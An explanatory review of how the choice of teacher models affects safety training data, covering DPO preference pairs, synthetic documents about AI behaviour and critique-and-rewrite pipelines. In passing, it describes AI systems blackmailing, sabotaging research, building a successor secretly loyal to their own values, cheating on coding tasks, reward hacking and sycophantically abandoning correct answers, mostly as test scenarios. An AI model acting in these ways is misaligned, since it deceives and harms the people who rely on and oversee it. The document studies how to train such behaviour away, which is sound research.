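A judge can rank only the answers a developer supplies, so the developer has to decide which models write them. In the broadest comparison so far, some of the least safe students were trained on pairs built in the obvious way for safety data, with the chosen answer from a strong, careful model and the rejected one from the student.

### What DPO rewards

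For a request x with chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, DPO minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

π_θ is the student in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before DPO. Each logarithm measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. The margin m is the chosen answer's change minus the rejected one's, scaled by the constant β, and σ is the logistic function. At the start, m = 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With a small β, the student has to change its probabilities a lot to reduce the loss.

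Suppose the request is again for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. A frontier model wrote the chosen answer: "I can't help with that. **A better option:** ask your neighbour for the password." The student wrote the rejected one: "sure, theres an app for that, just install it". The pair is meant to teach refusal, but the chosen answer also has capitals, correct punctuation and bold text. If these differences recur in every pair, the student can learn to write neatly instead. Suppose this adds 10 to the log-probability of the chosen answer and subtracts 10 from that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the margin is 2 and the loss falls to 0.13, although the student is no more likely to refuse.

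The shortcut also weakens the training toward refusal. Each pair's gradient is scaled by σ(−m), where m is the margin, and this factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 at a margin of 2. Once style alone has produced that margin, about three-quarters of the push toward refusing is gone. The student may then comply with a new harmful request, using neat steps in bold. If the student had written both answers, both would be carelessly typed, and the refusal would be the main difference between them.

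### Seven kinds of pair, six students

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the source of the answers matters in *More is Less*. They first trained six student models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then applied DPO with seven sets of pairs, all for the same 10,000 requests from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. In three sets, the rejected answer was always the student's own, and the preferred answer came from GPT-4o in one set, a larger open-weight model in another, and SafeRLHF's human-preferred answers in the third. In three more, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from the student's own attempts, from the six students together, or from those six plus GPT-4o and four larger models. The last set was SafeRLHF's original pairs with their human labels.

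The table gives each student's ASR in per cent on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last column averages the six.

| Pairs | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own answers, ranked | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |
| Eleven models, ranked | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| SafeRLHF's original pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
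| Six students, ranked | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| GPT-4o over student | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| Larger model over student | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Human-preferred over student | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |

Every student did best with pairs made from its own answers. Wang and colleagues emphasise that stronger models failed as sources of chosen answers, but the human-preferred answers, written by Alpaca models far weaker than GPT-4o, did just as badly. The strength of the outside source therefore doesn't seem to be the problem. In all three failed sets, every chosen answer came from outside and every rejected one came from the student. A developer who swapped GPT-4o for a weak open-weight teacher and kept that arrangement would probably get the same result.

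The choice of pairs made little difference to average general ability. When trained on pairs for 10,000 requests from the general dataset UltraFeedback, each student's average score on five benchmarks of knowledge and common sense varied by no more than two points across the seven sets of pairs. Some scores on individual benchmarks varied more. The newer Mistral model scored 37% on general knowledge when trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers to its own, compared with 47% when trained on UltraFeedback's original pairs, but a higher score on a test of common misconceptions offset the difference.

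These ASR figures are rough because each comes from only the first 100 AdvBench requests. At an ASR of 25%, the standard error is about 4 points, which is small beside the 40-point gap between the best and worst averages but leaves the order of the top few sets uncertain for several students. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o scored the answer 5 out of 5 for harm. The requests are plainly worded, such as one for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, so the results provide little evidence about disguised requests. The evaluation did not measure over-refusal.

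The order at the top changes under a second measure, which counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. When Wang and colleagues used it, the ranked answers of eleven models did best, with an average attack success rate of 36%, and the student's own ranked answers came second with 54%. The three fixed arrangements were still the worst, at 77% to 86%. This measure is crude because a student can decline in its own words, and one trained on its own answers may be especially likely to. The poor showing of the fixed arrangements is therefore a firmer result than the first place of self-generated pairs on the first measure.

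The first-place result for training on the student's own attempts also depends on the reward model. If it had scored harmful answers above safe ones, this training would have made the student less safe. As with self-generated SFT data, the student must also answer safely some of the time, and these students had already been trained on 50,000 safety examples.

### Telling the two answers apart

To explain the failures, Wang and colleagues compared two sets of preference pairs. In the first, GPT-4o's answer was preferred to the student's, and in the second, both answers came from the student. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps on the first set but declined slowly on the second. A near-zero loss alongside a high attack success rate suggests reward hacking, in which the student satisfies the training objective without learning the intended behaviour.

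They then tested how easily a simple classifier could tell chosen answers from rejected ones. A linear classifier represents an answer as a vector h, computes a weighted sum of its entries, and turns that sum into a score,

$$s=\sigma(w\cdot h+b).$$

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that chosen answers score near 1 and rejected ones near 0. If it succeeds, the two groups are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary divides them. GPT-4o's answers clustered at 1 and the student's at 0 with almost no overlap, whereas the scores of the student's own ranked answers overlapped considerably. Across the six students and the different sets, ASR was lowest at moderate separability. A student can learn a shortcut from very separable pairs, while barely separable pairs may differ too little to learn from.

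If a linear classifier can separate chosen answers from rejected ones, the two groups differ in some simple way, but that difference may be the one the developer wants. In a perfect safety dataset, the chosen answers might all be refusals and the rejected ones all compliant, and a linear classifier could easily separate those too. Separability alone therefore can't prove that a student learned a shortcut.

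Wang and colleagues looked for the shortcut but did not find it. Pairs that ranked human-preferred answers above the student's had given an ASR of 51%. Matching the average length of chosen and rejected answers in these pairs gave 49%, removing stray formatting gave 60%, and keeping only pairs whose two answers were equally relevant to the request gave 53%. With 100 test requests, none of these is clearly different from 51%.

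Wrong labels could explain part of the failure instead. In the fixed arrangements, nobody checked that the chosen answer was the safer one. People who choose between two harmful answers still have to mark one as preferred. The student, after its safety examples, may have refused the same request, and a pair that prefers the harmful answer to that refusal would teach it to comply. The ranked sets avoid this because the reward model compares the actual answers. Letting the reward model choose between GPT-4o's answer and the student's could separate the two explanations. *More is Less* describes this variant but leaves it out of the table of safety results.

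### A weak answer over a weaker one

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It proposes that a student can improve by learning the difference between two answers, even if both are worse than what it would write itself. SFT on the better answer would make such a student worse, but DPO can still improve it by moving it further in the direction from the worse answer to the better one.

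Their simplest experiment counted bold section headings. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters initially wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading ones, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs gave 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings gave 6.1. This is strong evidence for the hypothesis. It also illustrates the danger in *More is Less*, since a difference of one heading per pair was enough to ruin the student's style.

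In the main experiment, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a partly trained version of the open model Tülu 3. Tülu's developers had used large models to write answers and spent about $10,000 on having GPT-4o rank them. Geng and colleagues used no judge. They had one small model write every chosen answer and the next-smallest model in the same family write every rejected one. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the rejected ones, training on the pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average on 11 general benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu's own preference data raised it to 63.0.

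The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model itself averaged 57.5, so it was about as good as the student rather than weaker. The student also improved when the preferred answers came from models that were more clearly weaker. Training it to prefer answers from Llama-3.2-3B, which averaged 55.5, over those from its 1-billion-parameter relative raised its score to 61.1. Using Qwen2.5-1.5B, which averaged only 45.8, over the half-billion version raised it to 59.3.

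Preferring the larger model's answer was a good substitute for a judge, because GPT-4o picked the same answer in 80.5% of the pairs. Across 21 pairings of Qwen2.5 models, the student's gains grew with the difference in quality between the two answers until that difference reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. The student got worse in two pairings, where the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were preferred to those of the 32-billion or 14-billion model. Both answers in these pairs were much better than the student's own, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour.

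They also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a model's parameter vector and the ideal one, so that a perfect model has α = 1. With α_c for the better teacher, α_r for the worse one and α_0 for the student, training helps if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0 N,$$

where N measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the direction of the student's existing errors. Nothing here requires the better teacher to beat the student. In a model with many parameters, random errors rarely line up, so N is usually close to zero.

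The left side shrinks quickly as the student improves. With teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, it is 0.096 for a student that is right 80% of the time but 0.007 for one right 95% of the time. So even a small overlap in errors could cancel the benefit for a student that already refuses most harmful requests. Real language models also share much of their training text, so their errors are unlikely to be as independent as the proof assumes.

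### Safety under delta learning

Geng and colleagues tested the same students on six safety benchmarks, three for refusal and three for jailbreak resistance. Higher scores are better. The second column gives the chosen teacher's own jailbreak resistance minus the rejected teacher's.

| Preference data | Teachers' difference | General average | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
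| None | – | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | +4.3 | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | +6.1 | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Tülu 3's judged pairs | – | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | −13.5 | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |

Refusal of plain harmful requests hardly changed, but jailbreak resistance fell with every dataset. It fell most with the pair that gave the best general results. Geng and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen2.5-1.5B, so on safety this pair trained the student in the wrong direction. This explanation fits the last row but not the Llama pair, where the chosen teacher was the more resistant one and the student still lost 8 points. Geng and colleagues suggest that Tülu's requests, which all four datasets share, may reveal few useful differences in safety.

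Across the rows, the datasets that improved general performance more also reduced jailbreak resistance more. One possible reason is that these students became better at following instructions, including the elaborate ones that a jailbreak wraps around a harmful request. Four datasets are too few to establish this.

Delta learning slightly raised safety scores in later open models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its models, describes using it after further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B made the student worse. Pairing those traces with much poorer ones from Qwen3-0.6B made them useful again. With pairs for 200,000 requests, about 12,000 of them from safety datasets, the safety score rose from 64.8 to 65.3 for the 32-billion-parameter student and from 65.8 to 67.7 for the 7-billion-parameter one. So delta learning need not reduce safety, though these gains are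 too small to recommend it as a safety method. The chosen answers also came from a strong teacher, since Qwen3-32B is among the best open-weight models of its size.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a less visible side effect in a related model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They asked it factual questions it could answer correctly, had the user object, and measured how often it switched to a wrong answer. DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%. About half the pairs came from the same two Qwen3 models, and training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. With the chosen and rejected labels swapped, the rate was 0.6%. Qwen3-32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the student picked up that difference from pairs that contained no clear examples of it.

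### One source, two sources or many

The mathematics of DPO helps to reconcile these results. If model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is, as Blank and colleagues note, the logarithm of p_C/p_R, where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models give an answer. Substituting this for the reward in the DPO loss gives the student that would minimise it:

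$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This expression has no term for safety or quality. The student moves toward whatever C writes more often than R, and the exponent amplifies the difference. With β = 0.1, if C writes an answer twice as often as R, that answer's probability relative to one that both write equally often grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Training stops long before that point, but the formula shows why a one-heading difference could grow into 81 headings.

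In delta learning, C and R are usually related models trained in similar ways, so many of their habits cancel, and much of the remaining difference is the larger model's greater ability. When R is the student itself and C is another model, their habits don't cancel in this way. The student learns to shift from its own way of writing toward C's, and refusing is a small part of that shift. When the pair comes from ranking the student's own answers, C and R are the same model, and the label depends only on the reward model's preferences.

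On this account, *More is Less* and the delta learning hypothesis don't contradict each other. *More is Less* measured harmful answers, while Geng and colleagues tested the delta learning hypothesis mostly on mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. When they did measure jailbreak resistance, it fell. A model trained on preference pairs from two fixed models learns whatever differences there are between them, and one of two related models can be more capable than the other without being safer.

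Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, doubt that fixed pairs are reliable even for general ability. They work out how well a single irrelevant feature, such as bold text, predicts which answer is the chosen one. If the chosen model uses it in a share p_c of its answers and the rejected model in a share p_r, always guessing from that feature is right with probability

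$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If one model uses bold text in 90% of its answers and the other in 20%, guessing which model wrote an answer from bold text alone is right 85% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't lower this accuracy, because each model still uses bold text at the same rate. On answers to school mathematics problems, a classifier using only 11 formatting features told one pair of models apart with 83% accuracy and another pair with 100%, where chance is 50%.

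For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student, the original preference data, which used answers from many models and a model as judge, raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Geng and colleagues had found that the two kinds of data worked about equally well for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which scored 55.0 with the fixed pair and 54.8 with the judged data. The student's size and the choice of pair may both matter. In the study by Curci and colleagues, Qwen3-4B wrote longer answers than Qwen3-0.6B 82% of the time, which makes length an easy shortcut for the student to learn. In the study by Geng and colleagues, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average. But length can't be the whole reason, because Curci and colleagues also got poor results from OLMo 2 pairs with no such difference in length.

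Curci and colleagues found that drawing answers from nine models without a judge beat fixed pairs for three of the four students they tested, though it remained well behind the judged data. In *More is Less*, answers from a single model beat those from many. Both results follow if training works better when the source of an answer is less predictive of its label. The source predicts nothing when all answers come from one model, predicts the label perfectly in a fixed pair, and falls in between in a ranked pool. Average attack success rates in *More is Less* rise in that order, from 14% for one source to 22–28% for ranked pools and 54–57% for fixed pairs. Curci and colleagues did not measure safety, so only *More is Less* supports this order for harmful answers.

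A developer with only weak models therefore doesn't need a strong model to write the chosen answers. The student can write several answers to each request, and a small judge can rank them. The result depends heavily on the judge, and Afzali and colleagues found that a small judge can fail on answers the student has freshly written. Delta learning suggests another option, which nobody seems to have tried. A developer could pick two small related models because one is measurably harder to jailbreak, and have that one write the chosen answers even if it is smaller.

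## Documents about good behaviour written by cheap models

Requests, answers, reasoning traces and preference pairs show the student how to respond to a user. A teacher can also generate news articles, memos, research abstracts and stories that describe how an AI behaves. For the wifi request, the document might be a newspaper feature about a tenant who asked an AI assistant for help getting into a neighbour's network, and how the assistant declined and explained why. The student trains on this document as it would on any web page, during pretraining or midtraining.

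SFT counts only the answer in its loss. A document has no request and no answer, so for a document of T tokens training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where x_t is token t and x_{<t} is the text before it. The student therefore learns from every sentence, including any statistics that the teacher made up.

### How a description can change behaviour

Models learn from web text how different kinds of characters behave, including AI systems. People have written a great deal about machines that deceive their makers or escape control. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether a model trained on such text behaves like those machines when told it is an AI assistant.

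In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report signs of this in their own models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and the model misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. They think that where safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what pretraining led it to expect of an AI. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of chats without tools, so it largely left out scenarios in which the AI acts by itself.

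Documents may be better than chats at changing such expectations. Kutasov and colleagues turned sets of documents about Claude's character into questions and answers with the same content, then trained separate models on each version. The models trained on documents recalled the content better and made up less, although the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. This may be because models get most of their knowledge from documents, while a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

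### What the writer has to be able to do

A teacher model that answers a harmful request has to recognise the harm, decide how far to help, and word the reply. If the teacher writes documents about good behaviour instead, the developer can do the first two steps, and the teacher only has to describe the chosen situation and response in readable prose. The documents rarely need dangerous details, so the teacher has less reason to refuse. One clumsy document also does little damage among thousands that describe the same behaviour.

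Tice and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model at the time, to write 4,174 scenarios from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety, each with an aligned and a misaligned choice. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Cheaper models then wrote documents based on 2,671 of the scenarios. For each of these, they wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which the AI chose well and about as many in which it chose badly, with its reasons for rejecting the alternative.

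Six models wrote the documents. Four were open-weight models with 12 to 32 billion parameters: Olmo-3-32B-Think, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 and Apriel-1.6-15B-Thinker. The other two, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were small proprietary models. Together, the six models produced 14.9 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens.

Writing these documents is harder if the developer doesn't specify what the AI in them should do. A model that must decide this for itself when two duties conflict needs the same judgement as one answering a difficult request. Giving good reasons for the decision may be just as demanding. Kutasov and colleagues found that chat examples worked much better when the assistant explained the ethics of its decision than when it merely acted well, and the same could be true of documents.

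### What the documents did to a small model

Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the tokens. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between the two actions in each scenario. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

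| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters most because a model could do well on the covered scenarios by memorizing the documents. The uncovered scenarios came from a textbook that the document writers never used, and the improvement on them was about as large. However, Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same two-option format, so the uncovered scenarios are still fairly similar to the covered ones.

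The improvement persisted after further training. All the models went through supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then DPO. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the one trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Adding the documents only in the last billion tokens of base training, where they made up half the text, worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (15.2% against 13.2% after post-training) and used about a tenth as much synthetic text. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing base model.

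Training on the documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 0.49 to between 0.45 and 0.47. Each model came from a single training run, so some of that drop could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that a group of cheap models can write documents that change a student model's choices, at least when a frontier model has written the scenarios. It doesn't show how the six cheap models compare, because every student was trained on a mixture of their documents.

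### Conversations and agents

Choosing between two written options differs greatly from the work of an AI agent, which uses tools over many steps. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's small reasoning models. One copy of the model trained on about 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then had SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, but no safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

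On the multiple-choice scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original experiment. In more realistic conversations, the two copies that had read documents usually scored about the same as each other, and at least as high as the third copy. Documents about bad behaviour even gave better results on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, whatever the AI in the story chose.

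The agentic tests looked for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on coding tasks that can't be done honestly. The copy trained on good examples was the best of the three on two of these tests and the worst on another, and the averages did not differ significantly. This counts against the documents as a safety measure for agents, but it doesn't show that cheap models were the problem, because OpenAI had no comparison set written by a stronger model. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

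Anthropic had better results with documents about its constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on these documents and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, its blackmail rate in a fictional dilemma fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller experiment, a pretrained model wrote 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow the constitution. Training on these stories also reduced misbehaviour, although none was specifically about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

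The two companies' findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI ran a version of the same blackmail scenario, and it was one of the few tests on which good examples clearly beat bad ones. Anthropic's documents also described the character and principles of the assistant being trained, while the ones OpenAI borrowed described many fictional AIs. Anthropic's may have worked better because of that difference, the amount of text, or the rest of the training. The fall from 65% to 19% shows that documents can change how a model acts in at least one agentic scenario, but it doesn't show how capable the model writing them has to be.

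### Three writers and one template

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) directly compared models as document writers in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They wanted Llama-3.1-8B to show more concern for animals. They chose this value partly because ordinary safety training rarely covers it, so the effect of new data is easier to see. Their benchmark has 26 questions, such as how a city might move a colony of foxes out of a park. A judge model marks each answer as pass or fail on criteria such as whether it considers the animals' interests and suggests less harmful options.

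Each document came from a template whose gaps a program filled at random from lists of 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, 8 types of document and 7 styles of argument. The template also supplied the main claim, worded as a research finding, that an AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest develops compassion for non-human beings. The template included instructions to sound authoritative and use realistic statistics. In one of the resulting memos, a garden in Singapore is said to have reduced the displacement of urban foxes by 65%, a figure that the model appears to have invented.

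Such documents had a strong effect at first. A chat model trained on them scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for one trained on questions and answers about animals, though the first model trained on about 27 times as many tokens. After 2,500 ordinary chat examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 the difference had almost disappeared. The effect that Tice and colleagues found lasted through far more post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may be the reason, since they added documents to a finished chat model instead of a base model. In a separate test on a base model, the documents made no difference to jailbreak resistance, so greater concern for animals didn't make the model more cautious about harmful requests.

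For the comparison of writers, three small proprietary models each wrote 1,000 documents from the template, and a separate copy of the base Llama model was trained on each set. The copy trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's documents scored 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. The base model had scored 10.2% before this training, so all three sets seem to have helped. However, ordinary chat data alone had raised that score to between 17% and 20%, just by making the model better at answering questions.

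A gap of eight or nine points is large for documents written to the same instructions. In another experiment, chat models trained on animal documents differed by only 11 points from those trained on documents about urban density, an unrelated subject. Brazilek and Tidmarsh propose that Gemini did best because Google optimised it for following instructions across many tasks, while xAI had concentrated on reasoning and mathematics for Grok, and Anthropic on speed and efficiency for Haiku. They did not test this explanation, and it fits poorly with Google presenting Flash-Lite as a low-latency model.

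The set-up may have favoured Gemini. It was the project's default writer, so the template had probably been adjusted until Gemini's documents worked. The same Gemini model also judged the students' answers, and may have given higher marks to answers that resembled its own writing. In one published example of its marking, it goes through a list of phrases such as "based on current evidence", which a student could pick up from the style of the documents without giving animal welfare any more weight. Nobody has checked the judge's marks against those of human experts.

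The template could also have put the other models at a disadvantage. A model that tends to avoid inventing research findings might hedge them or leave them out, and the student would then be trained on a weaker version of the claim. I don't know whether Haiku or Grok did this, but reading a sample of their documents would settle it. The number of documents was fixed, so a model that wrote shorter ones would have given the student less text. Each score also comes from one training run, so the small p-values (0.0002 and 0.0009) don't account for variation between runs. The result supports trying several cheap models before generating a large corpus, but it is only weak evidence for choosing Gemini.

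### Generator size in pretraining data

Research on general pretraining has tested the effect of the writing model's size more thoroughly. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same web pages, either as clear, well-structured prose or as questions and answers. They then trained about 200 models, each with 1 billion parameters, on ordinary web text mixed with 0.5% to 20% rewritten text. They measured validation loss, which is how badly a trained model predicts text it hasn't seen.

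Text from the 8-billion-parameter model consistently beat text from the 3-billion one. Text from the 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion model's on questions and answers and consistently worse on prose. Kang and colleagues suggest that variety, stylistic quirks or how closely a model follows its instructions may matter more than size once a model is large enough.

That level was even lower in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Hugging Face. The researchers had Gemma 3 models of five sizes turn web pages into mathematical word problems with solutions. They then trained students on an equal mix of this material and good web text, and averaged each student's scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reading and reasoning.

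| Student's parameters | 270M writer | 1B writer | 4B writer | 12B writer | 27B writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The smallest writer was the worst for every student, but beyond 1 billion parameters, a larger writer did not consistently help. Even the largest student, with six times as many parameters as the 1-billion writer, gained only 0.21 points from the 12-billion one. The two studies found different sizes at which larger writers stop helping, perhaps because they used different model generations, instructions and measures.

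Neither study measured safety, and both gave the writer model a page to work from, much as Tice's cheap models worked from scenarios written by Opus 4.5. Having that source material may be why small writers did so well. When Kang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters from little more than keywords, students trained only on those chapters predicted ordinary text notably worse than students trained on web pages. Rewritten pages caused no such drop. The plateau also moved when the writing task was harder. Niklaus and colleagues got a score of 14.58 with the 4-billion-parameter writer and 13.72 with the 1-billion one when the instructions were to plan and reason before rewriting in the original author's voice. A document that must argue convincingly that an AI should accept being shut down is probably closer to this task than to simple rewording.

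Among writer models above 1 billion parameters, family mattered more than size. Averaged over four formats, students scored 16.55 with SmolLM2 as the writer and 14.49 with Qwen3, although both writers had 1.7 billion parameters. Qwen3 followed instructions better. In a sample of 1,000 word problems, all of Qwen3's had a complete problem and solution, compared with 68% of SmolLM2's. But 115 of Qwen3's opened with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Niklaus and colleagues think such uniform text leaves the student with little new to learn. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it specifically to rewrite text, which may explain part of its lead.

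Variety may matter less, or differently, when the aim is to change a model's values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh repeated key phrases across their documents to tie the idea of an AI assistant to concern for animals, and varied only the setting. They did not test more varied wording. Tice and colleagues split the writing among six models, so no single model's usual opening could dominate the corpus.

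## Critique, rewriting and filtering

If critique, rewriting and filtering can repair a teacher's drafts well enough, a developer could use a weak model to write them and reserve its money and effort for correcting them.

### Anthropic's advice dataset

The clearest evidence comes from the same Anthropic post that tested documents about Claude's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in honeypots, fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs.

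They first trained it on scenarios very similar to the test. Claude generated about 10,000 transcripts, and a judge model kept only those in which the AI resisted the temptation. Training on these reduced the rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Claude's own training worked even worse, probably because that model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations.

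Next they added instructions to the teacher's system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. In the best version, they told the teacher to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and work openly within established rules. They filtered the transcripts as before and deleted the instructions before training. The teacher now explained its ethical reasons more often, and the misalignment rate fell to about 3%. The difference remained when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. Filtering alone can't add such explanations because it only selects from what the teacher has written.

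For the advice dataset, they had the user face the dilemma instead of the AI. They split the constitution into sections and generated scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude drafted the user's request, then reviewed and rewrote it. Claude then answered the request under a system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution. It compared the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

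| Training data | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|
| None of these datasets | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for the right action | 15% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning drawn out | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice dataset, all steps | about 1% |
| Advice dataset, requests not rewritten | 2% |
| Advice dataset, answers not rewritten | 19% |

The advice dataset matched the largest honeypot set with one twenty-eighth of the text. Skipping the request rewrites changed the result by 2%, which was within the margin of error, while skipping the answer rewrites removed nearly all of the benefit.

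Sonnet 4 both wrote and rewrote these drafts, so the improvement didn't come from a stronger model. Sonnet 4 was also the student, so the original drafts may have been too similar to its own plain samples to teach it much. But a system prompt alone was enough for the honeypots, where the training scenarios closely resembled the tests. Rewriting may matter more when the student has to apply a principle learned from advising users to its own actions.

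Claude Opus 4 was more capable than Sonnet 4 but more prone to this kind of misbehaviour, so Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4, the most capable model that behaved well by default on this data. Although weaker than Opus 4, Sonnet 4 still belonged to Anthropic's frontier family, and elsewhere the post describes using the frontier model of the time for every step. The post does not report training a student on data from Opus 4, so rewriting might have corrected that model's drafts too.

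### Where to spend the best model

In 2026, a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind adapted Anthropic's method to give Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits. The teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote scenarios that tested one trait each and turned them into user requests. It answered each request with the trait in its system prompt, then refined the answer in a separate conversation. The team then removed unrealistic answers and near-duplicate requests, and used answers written without the trait to improve the requests. If one of these answers was full of platitudes, the request was probably too vague, and the team could add details that forced a more specific reply.

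The team advises developers on a tight budget to use their most expensive model only for critique and rewriting. It reports that a model can produce a better answer by critiquing a bad draft than in a single attempt, as long as it may rewrite the draft from scratch. This may be because faults are easier to see once the answer exists. The advice is based on practical experience, not a test. The team used Gemini 3.1 Pro for both drafting and refining, and reported no ablation that split the two jobs between a cheap model and an expensive one.

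*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. The goal was for models to give more helpful answers to sensitive requests without becoming less safe. Each model reworded the request to bring out a legitimate need behind it, then used the reworded version to rewrite its original answer. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, compared the new answers with the originals.

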